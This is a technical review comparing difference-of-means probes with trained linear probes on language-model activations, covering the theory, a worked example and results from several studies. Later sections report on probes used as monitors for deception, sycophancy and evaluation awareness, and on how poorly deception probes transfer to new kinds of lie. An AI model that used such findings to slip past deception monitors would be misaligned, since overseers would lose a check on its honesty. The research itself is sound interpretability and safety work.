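Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are a linear function of h, which is true here. With unlimited data and no penalty, it therefore finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ. Linear discriminant analysis and Marks and Tegmark's IID mass-mean probe use the same direction.

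Marks and Tegmark reach the result by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction within a class. In the whitened space the classes are two round clouds, and by symmetry the best separating direction runs from one mean to the other. Converting that direction back to the original space gives Σ⁻¹δ. The same symmetry applies to unpenalised hinge loss with balanced classes, so under these assumptions the SVM finds the same direction.

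The corrected direction points the same way as δ exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σ scales δ without turning it. Variation along δ within a class is then uncorrelated with variation in any perpendicular direction, so measurements in those directions can't help cancel the noise along δ. In the simplest case, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the variance is equal in all directions.

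The six points are a long way from that case. Within each class they lie exactly on a diagonal line, so Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. Adding 1/3 gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 8/3 \\ 8/3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (9, -8)$$

This direction is close to the SVM's (1, −1) and also separates the six points perfectly. Adding a larger number brings the direction back towards δ. Adding 8/3 instead of 1/3, for example, gives (2, −1).

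If the two classes were Gaussian with these means and this covariance, δ would have an AUROC of 0.79 on new data and the corrected direction would have 0.96. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives a formula for the size of this gain in terms of the squared separation, which is the squared gap between the classes' average scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. When two variables have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and only one of them differs in mean between the classes, using both instead of that one alone multiplies the squared separation by 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ is 8/9, so the factor is about 4.8. Keeping only the variables whose class means differ would lose this gain.

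There is a limit to how much diffMean can lose. Let K be the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. An inequality that Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, apply to a related classifier implies that

$$\frac{\text{separation with } \delta}{\text{best possible separation}} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}$$

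where separation is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations. In the example K is 17, so the bound is 0.46, and diffMean does no better than the bound. Its classes are 1.15 standard deviations apart, against 2.52 for the best direction. When K is 100 the bound is only 0.20, which guarantees very little.

### The separator and the concept's direction

A direction can separate the classes better without being closer to how the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark argue this using a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature varies from statement to statement, independently of truth.

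The six points fit this description because each is the sum of a truth part and a nuisance part. The truth part is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and the nuisance part is −2, 0 or 2 times (1, 1). The nuisance part averages zero in both classes, so it cancels in the subtraction and δ points exactly along the truth direction. But this direction separates the classes poorly, because the nuisance feature also changes an activation's score along it. The SVM direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the nuisance feature doesn't affect scores along it. The SVM direction therefore separates the statements perfectly, though it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

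Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, define the two directions separately. The normal of the separating hyperplane is the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary between the regions that a probe classifies as positive and negative. The translation direction is the direction in which an activation has to move for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. The two coincide if the other features lie in directions perpendicular to the translation direction, but can differ otherwise.

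The difference matters when a researcher changes the activations. Adding (2, 0) to any of the three negative points produces one of the positive points. Adding (1, −1) changes the truth part by the same amount but also lowers the nuisance feature by 1, since (1, −1) = (2, 0) − (1, 1). This is one proposed reason for steering with δ even when a trained probe is the better classifier.

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), as in the six-point example. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the brain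 would wrongly conclude that both channels contained the signal. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut.

They call the classifier's weights a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and its weights mix the two jobs together. To get a pattern a from a filter w, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance of the whole dataset, Σₓ, which includes the difference between the classes. For the six points this gives

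$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 11/3 & 8/3 \\ 8/3 & 8/3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the direction of δ. The conversion works because Σₓw is the covariance between each number in the activation and the probe's score. The covariance between each number and the label is proportional to δ, so the closer the score is to the label, the closer the result is to δ.

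For linear discriminant analysis, the conversion gives δ exactly on any dataset. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, a paper on software for analysing brain recordings, notes that the converted weights are equivalent to the difference between the two classes. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the conversion to SVM weights, where the result usually only approximates δ. A researcher who has the labelled activations can compute δ directly, so the conversion is mainly useful for learning what an existing probe's score varies with.

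The directions also differ in how well removing them deletes the concept from the activations. Marks and Tegmark draw on a 2023 theorem by Belrose and colleagues: if the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than giving every example the same answer. Removing the component along δ makes the means equal, so it removes everything a linear probe could use, even though δ is the poorer separator. In the example, only the second number remains, and it takes the values −2, 0 and 2 in both classes. Removing the component along (1, −1), which separates the classes perfectly, leaves the position along the diagonal, which still has an AUROC of 0.67.

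### When nuisance features differ between the classes

δ is no longer the concept's own direction if a nuisance feature has a different average in each class, as anger might in the rhetorical questions. Suppose the nuisance feature in the six-point example were 1 higher, on average, among the true statements. Then δ would be (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), about 18 degrees away from the truth direction. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the way the examples were chosen.

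The trained separator would not change, because the points would still lie on the same two diagonal lines and (1, −1) would still separate them regardless of the nuisance feature. A trained probe can therefore be less affected by an imbalance than diffMean is, if the nuisance feature also varies a lot within each class. Haufe and colleagues' conversion doesn't help here, because it would turn (1, −1) into the contaminated direction (3, 1).

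If the nuisance feature always had one value in true statements and another in false ones, neither method could distinguish it from truth without examples that break this pattern.

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of statements about cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." For the false statements, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so that statements ending in "China" would not be mostly false or mostly true. But truth still had a correlation of 0.85 with the text's probability under LLaMA-2-70B, one of the models they studied. A direction computed from these statements could therefore partly measure how probable the text is.

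Adding negated statements helps because the correlation between truth and probability is −0.63 for them. LLaMA-2-70B tends to predict "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the false statement more probable. Combining the original and negated statements offsets much of the difference in probability between true and false statements. This works only for nuisance features whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

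### Few examples and many dimensions

So far, the trained methods have had the advantage as classifiers, but the Gaussian result assumes that Σ and the class means are known exactly. In practice a researcher has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can lower accuracy by more than the correction raises it.

Bickel and Levina studied this for two Gaussian classes. They compared Fisher's rule, which uses the full estimated covariance, with an "independence rule", which divides each variable's mean difference by its variance and ignores correlations. The independence rule is the same as diffMean if the variables have equal variances, or if the researcher first divides each one by its within-class standard deviation. When the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The independence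 rule's worst-case error stays below a fixed limit as long as K, now computed from the correlations between the variables, stays bounded.

The limit can be loose. Bickel and Levina mention gene measurements from leukaemia patients for which K is about 30. For classes four standard deviations apart, their formula then gives the independence rule a worst-case error of 24%, compared with 2.3% for the ideal rule. They expect real results to be better than the worst case, and the independence rule did beat Fisher's on the leukaemia data. But if every variable is equally correlated with every other, K grows with the number of variables, and the independence rule's worst case is also no better than guessing.

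The comparison is also somewhat unfair to covariance correction because it uses a version of Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the training examples don't vary. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA (2013)* points out that the argument doesn't apply to covariance estimates that have an ordinary inverse, such as one with a small number added to the diagonal.

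Fan and Fan's *Annealed Independence Rules* shows that the independence rule, which ignores the covariance between variables, can still do no better than random guessing when it uses all the variables, because small errors in the estimated class means add up over thousands of dimensions.

A more recent result concerns diffMean more directly. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, study an "averaging classifier", which for balanced, centred classes is diffMean. They show that its worst-case error is as low as any method can achieve, up to constants, when Σ is unknown. In high dimensions it also has a better worst case than linear discriminant analysis, even if the latter uses the true Σ. The squared distance between the class means has to be large compared with

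$$\lVert\Sigma\rVert\left(1+\sqrt{r/n}\right) \;\text{ for averaging}, \qquad \lVert\Sigma\rVert\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right) \;\text{ for discriminant analysis}$$

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, n is the number of examples, p is the number of dimensions, and r is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. With 400 examples, 4,096 dimensions and an effective rank of 20, the two brackets come to 1.2 and 4.2. Discriminant analysis does worse because whitening magnifies the directions with little variance, along with the errors in the estimated means there.

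However, the worst case in this comparison is one in which δ points along the direction of greatest variance. That makes δ an eigenvector of Σ, so even a noise-free correction would leave its direction unchanged. In a case like the six points, where the correction more than doubles the separation, it may still help despite the noise it adds. Minsker and colleagues also show that discriminant analysis always does better when examples far outnumber dimensions and the classes are far enough apart to classify reliably.

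Results on penalties have a similar limitation. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture (2020)* analyses penalised classifiers on two Gaussian clouds. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions (2023)*, that analysis found that an infinitely strong penalty, which gives the diffMean direction, was best for balanced clouds, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions, for both hinge loss and squared error. With unbalanced clouds, the best penalty was finite. The balanced result is only limited support for diffMean, because when clouds have the same variance in every direction, δ is already the ideal direction and training can only add noise to it.

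An SVM and diffMean give nearly the same direction in some high-dimensional data. If the variation is spread evenly over far more directions than there are examples, the examples' deviations from their class means are almost perpendicular to one another. Minsker and colleagues show that every training example then lies exactly on the SVM's margin. When the variation is even enough, all the examples also have nearly equal influence, so the SVM direction is close to δ. Their condition is that the effective rank exceeds a multiple of n log n, where n is the number of examples. Even if a model used all of its 4,096 dimensions equally, this condition would allow at most about 600 examples, and fewer if the multiple is larger than 1.

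A researcher doesn't have to choose between ignoring the covariance and trusting a poor estimate of it. Adding a number γ to the diagonal of the estimated covariance gives the direction

$$(\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1}\delta$$

where I is the identity matrix. This runs from the fully corrected direction, when γ is close to zero, to δ, when γ is very large. For balanced classes and centred activations, it is also the direction that minimises squared error with an L2 penalty of strength γ. A researcher can choose γ on validation data, just as with the penalty in logistic regression. If the best value turns out to be very large, the data support using plain diffMean.

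## Which probe separates the classes better?

A trained probe usually separates the classes at least as well as diffMean when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. Its advantage is largest when it is trained on thousands of examples and the texts vary a lot in ways unrelated to the concept. DiffMean does about as well when there are few examples, and sometimes does better when the test texts are a different kind of text from the training texts.

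| Study and test texts | Training examples | DiffMean | Logistic regression | Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, harder sums with an unreliable speaker | 4,096 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Wu and colleagues, synthetic concepts | 144 per concept | 0.942 | 0.940 | – |
| Yao and colleagues, Twitter questions | 3,200 | about 0.8 | 0.85–0.9 | – |
| Yao and colleagues, Reddit questions | 384 | about 0.8 | 0.8–0.85 | – |
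| *How Language Models Choose Sides*, conflicting instructions | up to 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mishra and colleagues, medical answers in the training style | 800 | 0.754 | 0.776 | – |
| Mishra and colleagues, medical answers as clinical notes | 800 | 0.731 | 0.673 | – |

The figures are AUROCs, except for those on conflicting instructions, which are balanced accuracies.

The table includes only probes that researchers compared on the same data, because comparisons between separate studies are much weaker evidence. For example, Li and Kim (2026) used diffMean probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They note that an earlier study with logistic probes generally had higher accuracies. But the earlier study made its ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, whereas Li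 and Kim used specific grammatical errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. Li and Kim also read only the last layer of each model. Any of these differences could explain the gap in accuracy.

### Early results

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark computed probes from simple true and false statements and tested them on other datasets, so their results measure how well the probes transfer to new kinds of statement. DiffMean's average accuracy on those datasets was lower than logistic regression's in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and about the same in the two larger ones.

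Mallen and colleagues reported a clear advantage for diffMean in the same year. They finetuned eight language models to judge sums correctly if the prompt named "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it named "Bob". For Bob, a sum is true if the first digit of the answer is one too high, as in "3 + 29 = 42". They trained the probes on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number had at most two digits, and tested whether the probes could pick out the correct sums in Bob's prompts, where both numbers had at least four digits. DiffMean beat logistic regression by 0.06 or 0.07 AUROC in each of three prompt formats, even though it did relatively poorly on sums like the ones in its training set.

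A revised version of the paper, with 12 datasets, no longer shows a general advantage. The new datasets include questions about where cities are and whether a review is positive. The models' own answers had an AUROC of 0.53 on Bob's hard questions and 0.87 on Alice's, and the paper measures how much of this gap each probe closes. In an average that leaves out one of the larger models, diffMean and logistic regression both closed 68% of the gap, and the covariance-corrected direction closed 59%. The result also depended on the model and on how the researchers had finetuned it:

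- In Mistral 7B, diffMean closed 74% of the gap and logistic regression 63%. Since the two tied on average, logistic regression must have been slightly ahead in the other models.
- The main results come from models finetuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues finetuned all the weights instead, diffMean closed 57% of the gap and logistic regression 63%.

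Giving logistic regression more information helped more than changing the type of probe. When it received the activations for both possible answers to each question, it closed 76% of the gap.

### A tie on easy data

Wu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in January 2025. Their concepts came from automatically written descriptions, such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context". For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that included it, and the Gemma model they were studying wrote another 72 as negatives. The test set had about 72 more texts, including hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about mathematical roots, a hard negative might mention the roots of a tree.

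DiffMean had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the trained probe had 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages are over four model layers, and the two probes were further apart at some of them. In the larger Gemma model, diffMean was ahead by 0.022 at layer 20 and behind by 0.021 at layer 31.

These data were too easy to reveal much about the two methods. Wu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on word counts alone, and it reached 0.914, so a probe could do well by detecting certain words. The training classes also differed in ways unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a probe could learn to distinguish the two models' writing. For concepts about computer code, all the positives answered coding instructions, compared with only about 15% of the negatives.

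The trained probe also had a difficult task. Wu and colleagues trained it on single tokens and labeled every token in a positive text as positive, including words like "the" that were unrelated to the concept. But they chose its learning rate and other settings using 10 concepts that were also in the main test, which may have helped it slightly.

The paper is also unclear about how the token scores were combined into a score for the whole text. Its methods section describes taking the highest token score, but its results section describes taking the mean. With the maximum, a single unusual token can determine the text's score, so the choice could affect the two probes differently.

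### Strong nuisance variation

Trained probes had their clearest win in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which gave Llama-3.1-8B a system instruction, normally written by a developer, and a user instruction that contradicted it. One might ask for a reply in JSON and the other for plain prose. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicted which instruction the model would follow. The prompts covered 41 kinds of conflict, 50 tasks and five wording styles for each instruction.

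Each at its own best layer, diffMean reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 and logistic regression reached 0.92. A classifier that used only descriptive labels reached 0.80. Anyone who already had the labels would therefore gain very little from a diffMean score, though diffMean may also have picked up information that the labels don't describe. Logistic regression clearly picked up such information from the activations.

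Nuisance variation is a good explanation for the difference. Llama follows the system instruction much more often in some kinds of conflict than in others, so the two classes contain different mixtures of conflicts, and δ points partly from one mixture towards the other. The prompts within each class also vary widely in conflict, task and wording, which spreads out the diffMean scores and makes the classes overlap.

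One of the paper's plots supports this explanation. It shows each prompt's score against the main axis of the variation that remains after removing the probe's direction. The cloud of points is tilted for diffMean, so part of the score follows variation that a better direction could cancel. It is not tilted for logistic regression or the covariance-corrected direction. The six-point example shows the same difference.

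Centring the activations within each kind of conflict, as Miglani and colleagues did for programming problems, might therefore help diffMean considerably. It would remove the average difference between the kinds of conflict from δ, but not the variation between tasks and styles.

The 0.97 for the covariance-corrected direction is less certain than the other two results. The paper's main text mentions cross-validation only for logistic regression. Each Llama activation has 4,096 numbers, nearly as many as the 5,000 examples, so a corrected direction could fit those examples very closely by chance. If the researchers tested it on the same examples they used to compute it, 0.97 would be too high. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5. This would rule out the problem if they ran the check on the corrected direction, but the main text doesn't specify which probe they used.

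These accuracies are lower than the corresponding AUROCs would be. If each class's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a balanced accuracy of 0.81 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.89, and 0.92 to 0.98. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, which for diffMean was the midpoint between the two average scores. A poor threshold could explain some of diffMean's deficit, but probably not all 11 percentage points.

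### Few training examples

On the Twitter questions, Yao and colleagues found that the trained probes again separated the classes better than diffMean, but by a smaller margin. Logistic regression and the SVM performed alike, peaking at an AUROC near 0.9 in the middle layers, while diffMean reached about 0.8. Yao and colleagues found this unsurprising, because training optimises the separation between the classes and diffMean doesn't. However, the trained probes beat diffMean only slightly on the Reddit questions, so training must have helped less there.

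An obvious difference between the datasets is their size. Yao and colleagues reduced each activation to 64 numbers, which gave them 50 training examples per dimension on Twitter and only 6 on Reddit. For Gaussian classes, the cost of having so few examples can be estimated. Let D be the best possible separation between the classes in standard deviations, p the number of dimensions, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of positive and negative examples, with n their total. The covariance-corrected direction computed from those examples then has a squared separation of roughly

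$$D^2 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right) \cdot \frac{D^2}{D^2 + p\left(\frac{1}{n_{+}} + \frac{1}{n_{-}}\right)}$$

The first factor after D² is the loss from estimating the covariance, and the second is the loss from estimating the class means. If the best possible AUROC were 0.88 in both datasets, the estimated direction would reach about 0.87 with the 3,200 Twitter examples and about 0.83 with the 384 Reddit examples. Both values are within the ranges that Yao and colleagues report for their trained probes.

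The agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive. The best possible AUROC may differ between Twitter and Reddit, and penalised logistic regression should lose less than the formula implies. Errors in the class means also affect diffMean, even though it doesn't have to estimate a covariance. Each AUROC on the 484 Reddit test questions also has a standard error of about 0.02, so small gaps are hard to measure. Retraining the Twitter probes on a random 384 questions would be a better test. If the number of examples is the main cause, most of their lead over diffMean should disappear.

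Reducing the activations to 64 numbers probably helped the trained probes, because 384 examples are very few for thousands of dimensions. Yao and colleagues checked the reduction only for diffMean, so their check doesn't show how the trained probes would have done without it.

The number of training examples doesn't fully explain which probe does better. The probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides* and in Mallen and colleagues' first experiment had similar numbers of training examples, yet logistic regression did much better than diffMean in one and worse in the other. A major difference is that Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on prompts unlike the training prompts.

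### Test texts of a different kind

Mishra and colleagues provide a more controlled test of what happens when the texts change. They computed both probes from the textbook versions of their medical questions and answers, and then tested them on all four styles. Each cell of this table gives the AUROC for logistic regression first and for diffMean second:

| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
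|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.737 / 0.747 | 0.745 / 0.724 | 0.659 / 0.692 | 0.687 / 0.669 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.770 / 0.731 | 0.691 / 0.670 | 0.588 / 0.700 | 0.639 / 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 / 0.749 | 0.752 / 0.745 | 0.712 / 0.755 | 0.745 / 0.723 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.801 / 0.789 | 0.760 / 0.753 | 0.732 / 0.778 | 0.726 / 0.735 |
| Mean | 0.776 / 0.754 | 0.737 / 0.723 | 0.673 / 0.731 | 0.699 / 0.690 |

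The two probes have nearly equal average AUROCs over all 16 combinations, 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for diffMean. Logistic regression is slightly ahead in three of the styles. Its lead of 0.022 on textbook prose is small compared with the uncertainty of about ±0.06 in each model's AUROC. The comparison also favors logistic regression, because both probes used the layer where it did best on those same test questions.

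Clinical notes are the exception, because diffMean did better on them in all four models. The table understates its lead, which averaged 0.070 on the 100 questions that neither probe was trained on in any style. For the three styles other than textbook, the table's figures also include 400 questions whose textbook versions were in the training set, and training on those versions may have helped logistic regression more than diffMean.

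The contrast was stronger when Mishra and colleagues read the activations at the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question. Logistic regression then led diffMean by 0.072 on textbook prose, the training style (0.780 against 0.708), and trailed it by 0.118 on clinical notes (0.566 against 0.685). DiffMean's accuracy fell much less when the style changed.

The six-point example shows how this can happen. The trained direction (1, −1) separates those points perfectly because it cancels variation along the diagonal (1, 1). Suppose that in new texts the nuisance feature varies along (1, −1) instead, while truth still adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The positive points are then (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (3, −2), and the negative points are (−3, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). DiffMean's AUROC is still 0.78, but the trained probe's falls from 1 to 0.67, because the variation it cancels is gone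 and the new variation affects its scores more than diffMean's.

This example favours diffMean by construction. If the nuisance feature varied twice as much in the same direction, the trained probe would still be perfect, but diffMean would get worse. So the effect of a change in the texts on diffMean, relative to a trained probe, depends on which kinds of variation change. In Mishra and colleagues' results, logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of the three new styles.

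A change of style probably doesn't fully explain diffMean's lead on clinical notes either. When Mishra and colleagues trained the logistic probe on clinical notes, its AUROC on new notes rose by 0.053, from 0.631 to 0.684. Switching to diffMean and keeping the textbook training set raised AUROC more, by 0.070. The two gains aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers chose the layers differently. Still, if the change of style were the only problem, training on notes should have helped at least as much as changing the probe. Overfitting to only 800 training texts is a likely additional cause.

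Research on deception also suggests that the choice of training data usually matters more than the choice of linear probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), logistic probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so another method could hardly do better there. Results are much worse when the training and test data contain different kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared logistic regression with mass-mean and three other kinds of probe, and the logistic probes' AUROCs on three of the test datasets ranged from 0.31, well below chance, to 0.84.

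One alternative probe in that study repeatedly finds a separating direction and removes it. It stayed within 0.02 of logistic regression on all three datasets. Among the alternatives, a probe that represents truth separately from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) showed the clearest gains, but they were slight.

DiffMean can still be the best choice for a particular safety concept, as it was for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's study. The study used templated replies, which probably left little nuisance variation for a trained probe to cancel.

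### The penalty on the trained probe

How diffMean compares with logistic regression depends on the penalty used in the regression. Because a very strong penalty turns logistic regression into diffMean, a researcher who tries a wide enough range of penalties should rarely end up with a probe much worse than diffMean on texts like the validation texts. If diffMean does much better on such texts, the penalty was most likely too weak.

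Yao and colleagues selected their trained probes on validation data, but Mallen and colleagues used one fixed penalty for every model, and Mishra and colleagues used a standard setting (C = 1.0). Better-tuned penalties might therefore have reduced diffMean's lead on Bob's sums and on the clinical notes.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty made logistic regression rely too heavily on the textbook training data, and that diffMean did better on clinical notes because it has no penalty. But increasing the penalty moves the logistic direction towards δ, the diffMean direction, which did better on the notes. The penalty was more likely too weak to stop the logistic probe from fitting details of the 800 textbook examples in a space of thousands of dimensions.

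Repeating the experiment with a range of penalties would show which of the two explanations is correct. Strengthening the penalty should raise the AUROC on clinical notes towards diffMean's if the penalty was too weak, and weakening it should do so if Mishra and colleagues are right.

Tuning the penalty on the training style alone might not have solved the problem. At the first answer token, logistic regression scored 0.072 higher than diffMean on textbook prose, so a researcher with only textbook validation data would have had no reason to choose a penalty strong enough to reproduce diffMean. Choosing a good penalty for clinical notes would have required some labelled clinical notes, which the researcher could also have added to the training set. When Mishra and colleagues trained the logistic probe on a mixture of all four styles, its AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three styles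 other than textbook and fell by at most 0.033 on textbook prose.

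## When do its scores agree with those of trained probes?

A diffMean probe and a trained probe give similar scores when the trained probe separates the classes only slightly better and was trained on enough examples to find its direction reliably. Two probes with equal AUROCs can still score examples differently, and scores can be similar even when the cosine similarity between the probes' directions is low. On Yao and colleagues' data on rhetorical questions, diffMean agreed only moderately with the trained probes, and it agreed least about which questions were the most rhetorical.

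### Why equal AUROCs allow different rankings

AUROC doesn't depend on the order of scores within each class, so probes with equal AUROCs can rank the positive examples differently. A fairly high correlation between two probes' scores over all examples can also come entirely from the gap between the classes. If two probes perfectly separate two large classes of equal size, but their rankings within each class are unrelated, the Spearman correlation between their scores is still 0.75.

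A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a probe's scores measure degree within a class. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested linear probes for evaluation prompts on six models, and their peak AUROCs were above 0.70. But the absolute rank correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of the response stayed below 0.19 at every layer, which suggests that the probes did not capture what makes a model mention that it is being tested. The scores could still have tracked something the model represented but did not write, since the judge rated only the responses.

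### The correlation between two sets of scores

The direct way to compare two probes is to correlate their scores. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two directions and C the total covariance of the activations, which includes the difference between the class means. The Pearson correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{w_1^{\top} C\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top} C\, w_1 \cdot w_2^{\top} C\, w_2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the scores' ranks. When the scores follow bell curves, the two correlations are close. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.79.

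In the six-point example, diffMean's direction is (1, 0) and the SVM's is (1, −1). Their scores have a covariance of 1 and variances of 11/3 and 1, so the Pearson correlation is 1/√(11/3), or 0.52. The Spearman correlation is 0.50. All of this comes from the gap between the classes. The SVM gives every positive example a score of 1, while diffMean spreads the same three examples widely, so there is no agreement within the class. (Strictly, the correlation within a class is undefined here, because one set of scores doesn't vary.)

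Replacing C with the within-class covariance Σ removes the gap between the classes and gives the average agreement within them. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives cosine similarity. Cosine similarity therefore measures score agreement correctly if the activations vary equally in all directions, but it can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose an activation had two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1:

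| Two directions | Cosine similarity | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 10) | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.98 |

In the first row the directions are almost perpendicular, but the second number varies so little that even a weight of 10 hardly affects the scores. In the second row the directions differ only in the sign of a small weight. That weight is on the number that varies most, so the two probes rank examples in nearly opposite orders.

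Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most of the variation lay in fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The paper calls the correlation formula "Mahalanobis cosine similarity" when C comes from the test data, and uses it to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would separate the classes in another. It accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

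*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models, several layers and three groups of concepts. The correlation formula always accounted for at least 93% of the variance, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 6% to 72%.

Cosine similarity also depends on how each coordinate of the activations is scaled. If a researcher doubles the same coordinate in every activation and halves each probe's weight on it, all the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the probes usually changes. Many researchers standardise activations before training, so the cosine can depend on whether they converted the weights back to the original scale before computing it.

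### A benchmark for Gaussian classes

If a trained probe separates the classes better than diffMean does, their scores must disagree to some extent. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the amount of disagreement can be calculated from the two AUROCs.

With unlimited data, the trained direction is Σ⁻¹δ. Within a class, the covariance between its scores and diffMean's is δᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ, which is simply ‖δ‖². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

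$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}\,\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}} = \frac{d'_{\text{diffMean}}}{d'_{\text{best}}}$$

A probe's class separation, d′, is the gap between its average scores for the two classes, measured in within-class standard deviations. It is ‖δ‖²/√(δᵀΣδ) for diffMean and √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) for the best direction. If diffMean achieves 70% of the best possible separation, its scores correlate at 0.70 with the best probe's scores within each class.

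The separation also determines the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The gap between the classes raises the correlation over all examples. For balanced classes it is

$$r_{\text{all}} = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{\frac{1 + d'^{\,2}_{\text{best}}/4}{1 + d'^{\,2}_{\text{diffMean}}/4}}$$

Ying and colleagues prove these relations for any direction compared with Σ⁻¹δ. As an illustration, the next table applies them to a diffMean probe with an AUROC of 0.80. The table's correlations are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a study.

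| Best probe's AUROC | Correlation within classes | Correlation over all examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Even a modest gap in AUROC between the two probes implies that their scores disagree a lot. When the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.88, roughly as on the Twitter questions, the two sets of scores share only about half of their variance within a class.

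The first row applies only when one of the probes is the best possible, so it doesn't contradict the warning about equal AUROCs. If the best AUROC is 0.88, two probes that both reach 0.80 can have any within-class correlation from about 0.03 to 1, because they can deviate from the best direction in different ways. Consistent with this, Ying and colleagues found that the correlation formula accounted for only 79% of the variance in AUROC when they used diffMean instead of a trained probe as the reference direction.

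The cosine is also misleading in the Gaussian version of the six-point example. The cosine between the DiffMean direction and the corrected direction is 0.75, but the within-class correlation between their scores is only 0.46. DiffMean has an AUROC of 0.79, and the corrected direction has an AUROC of 0.96.

### Agreement on rhetorical questions

Yao and colleagues compared all three probes on the same test questions at each layer. Logistic regression and the SVM gave nearly the same result in every setting, with a cosine close to 1 and almost identical rankings. Their agreement doesn't independently confirm that they found the right direction, because both trained on the same examples and would share any errors caused by an unrepresentative sample.

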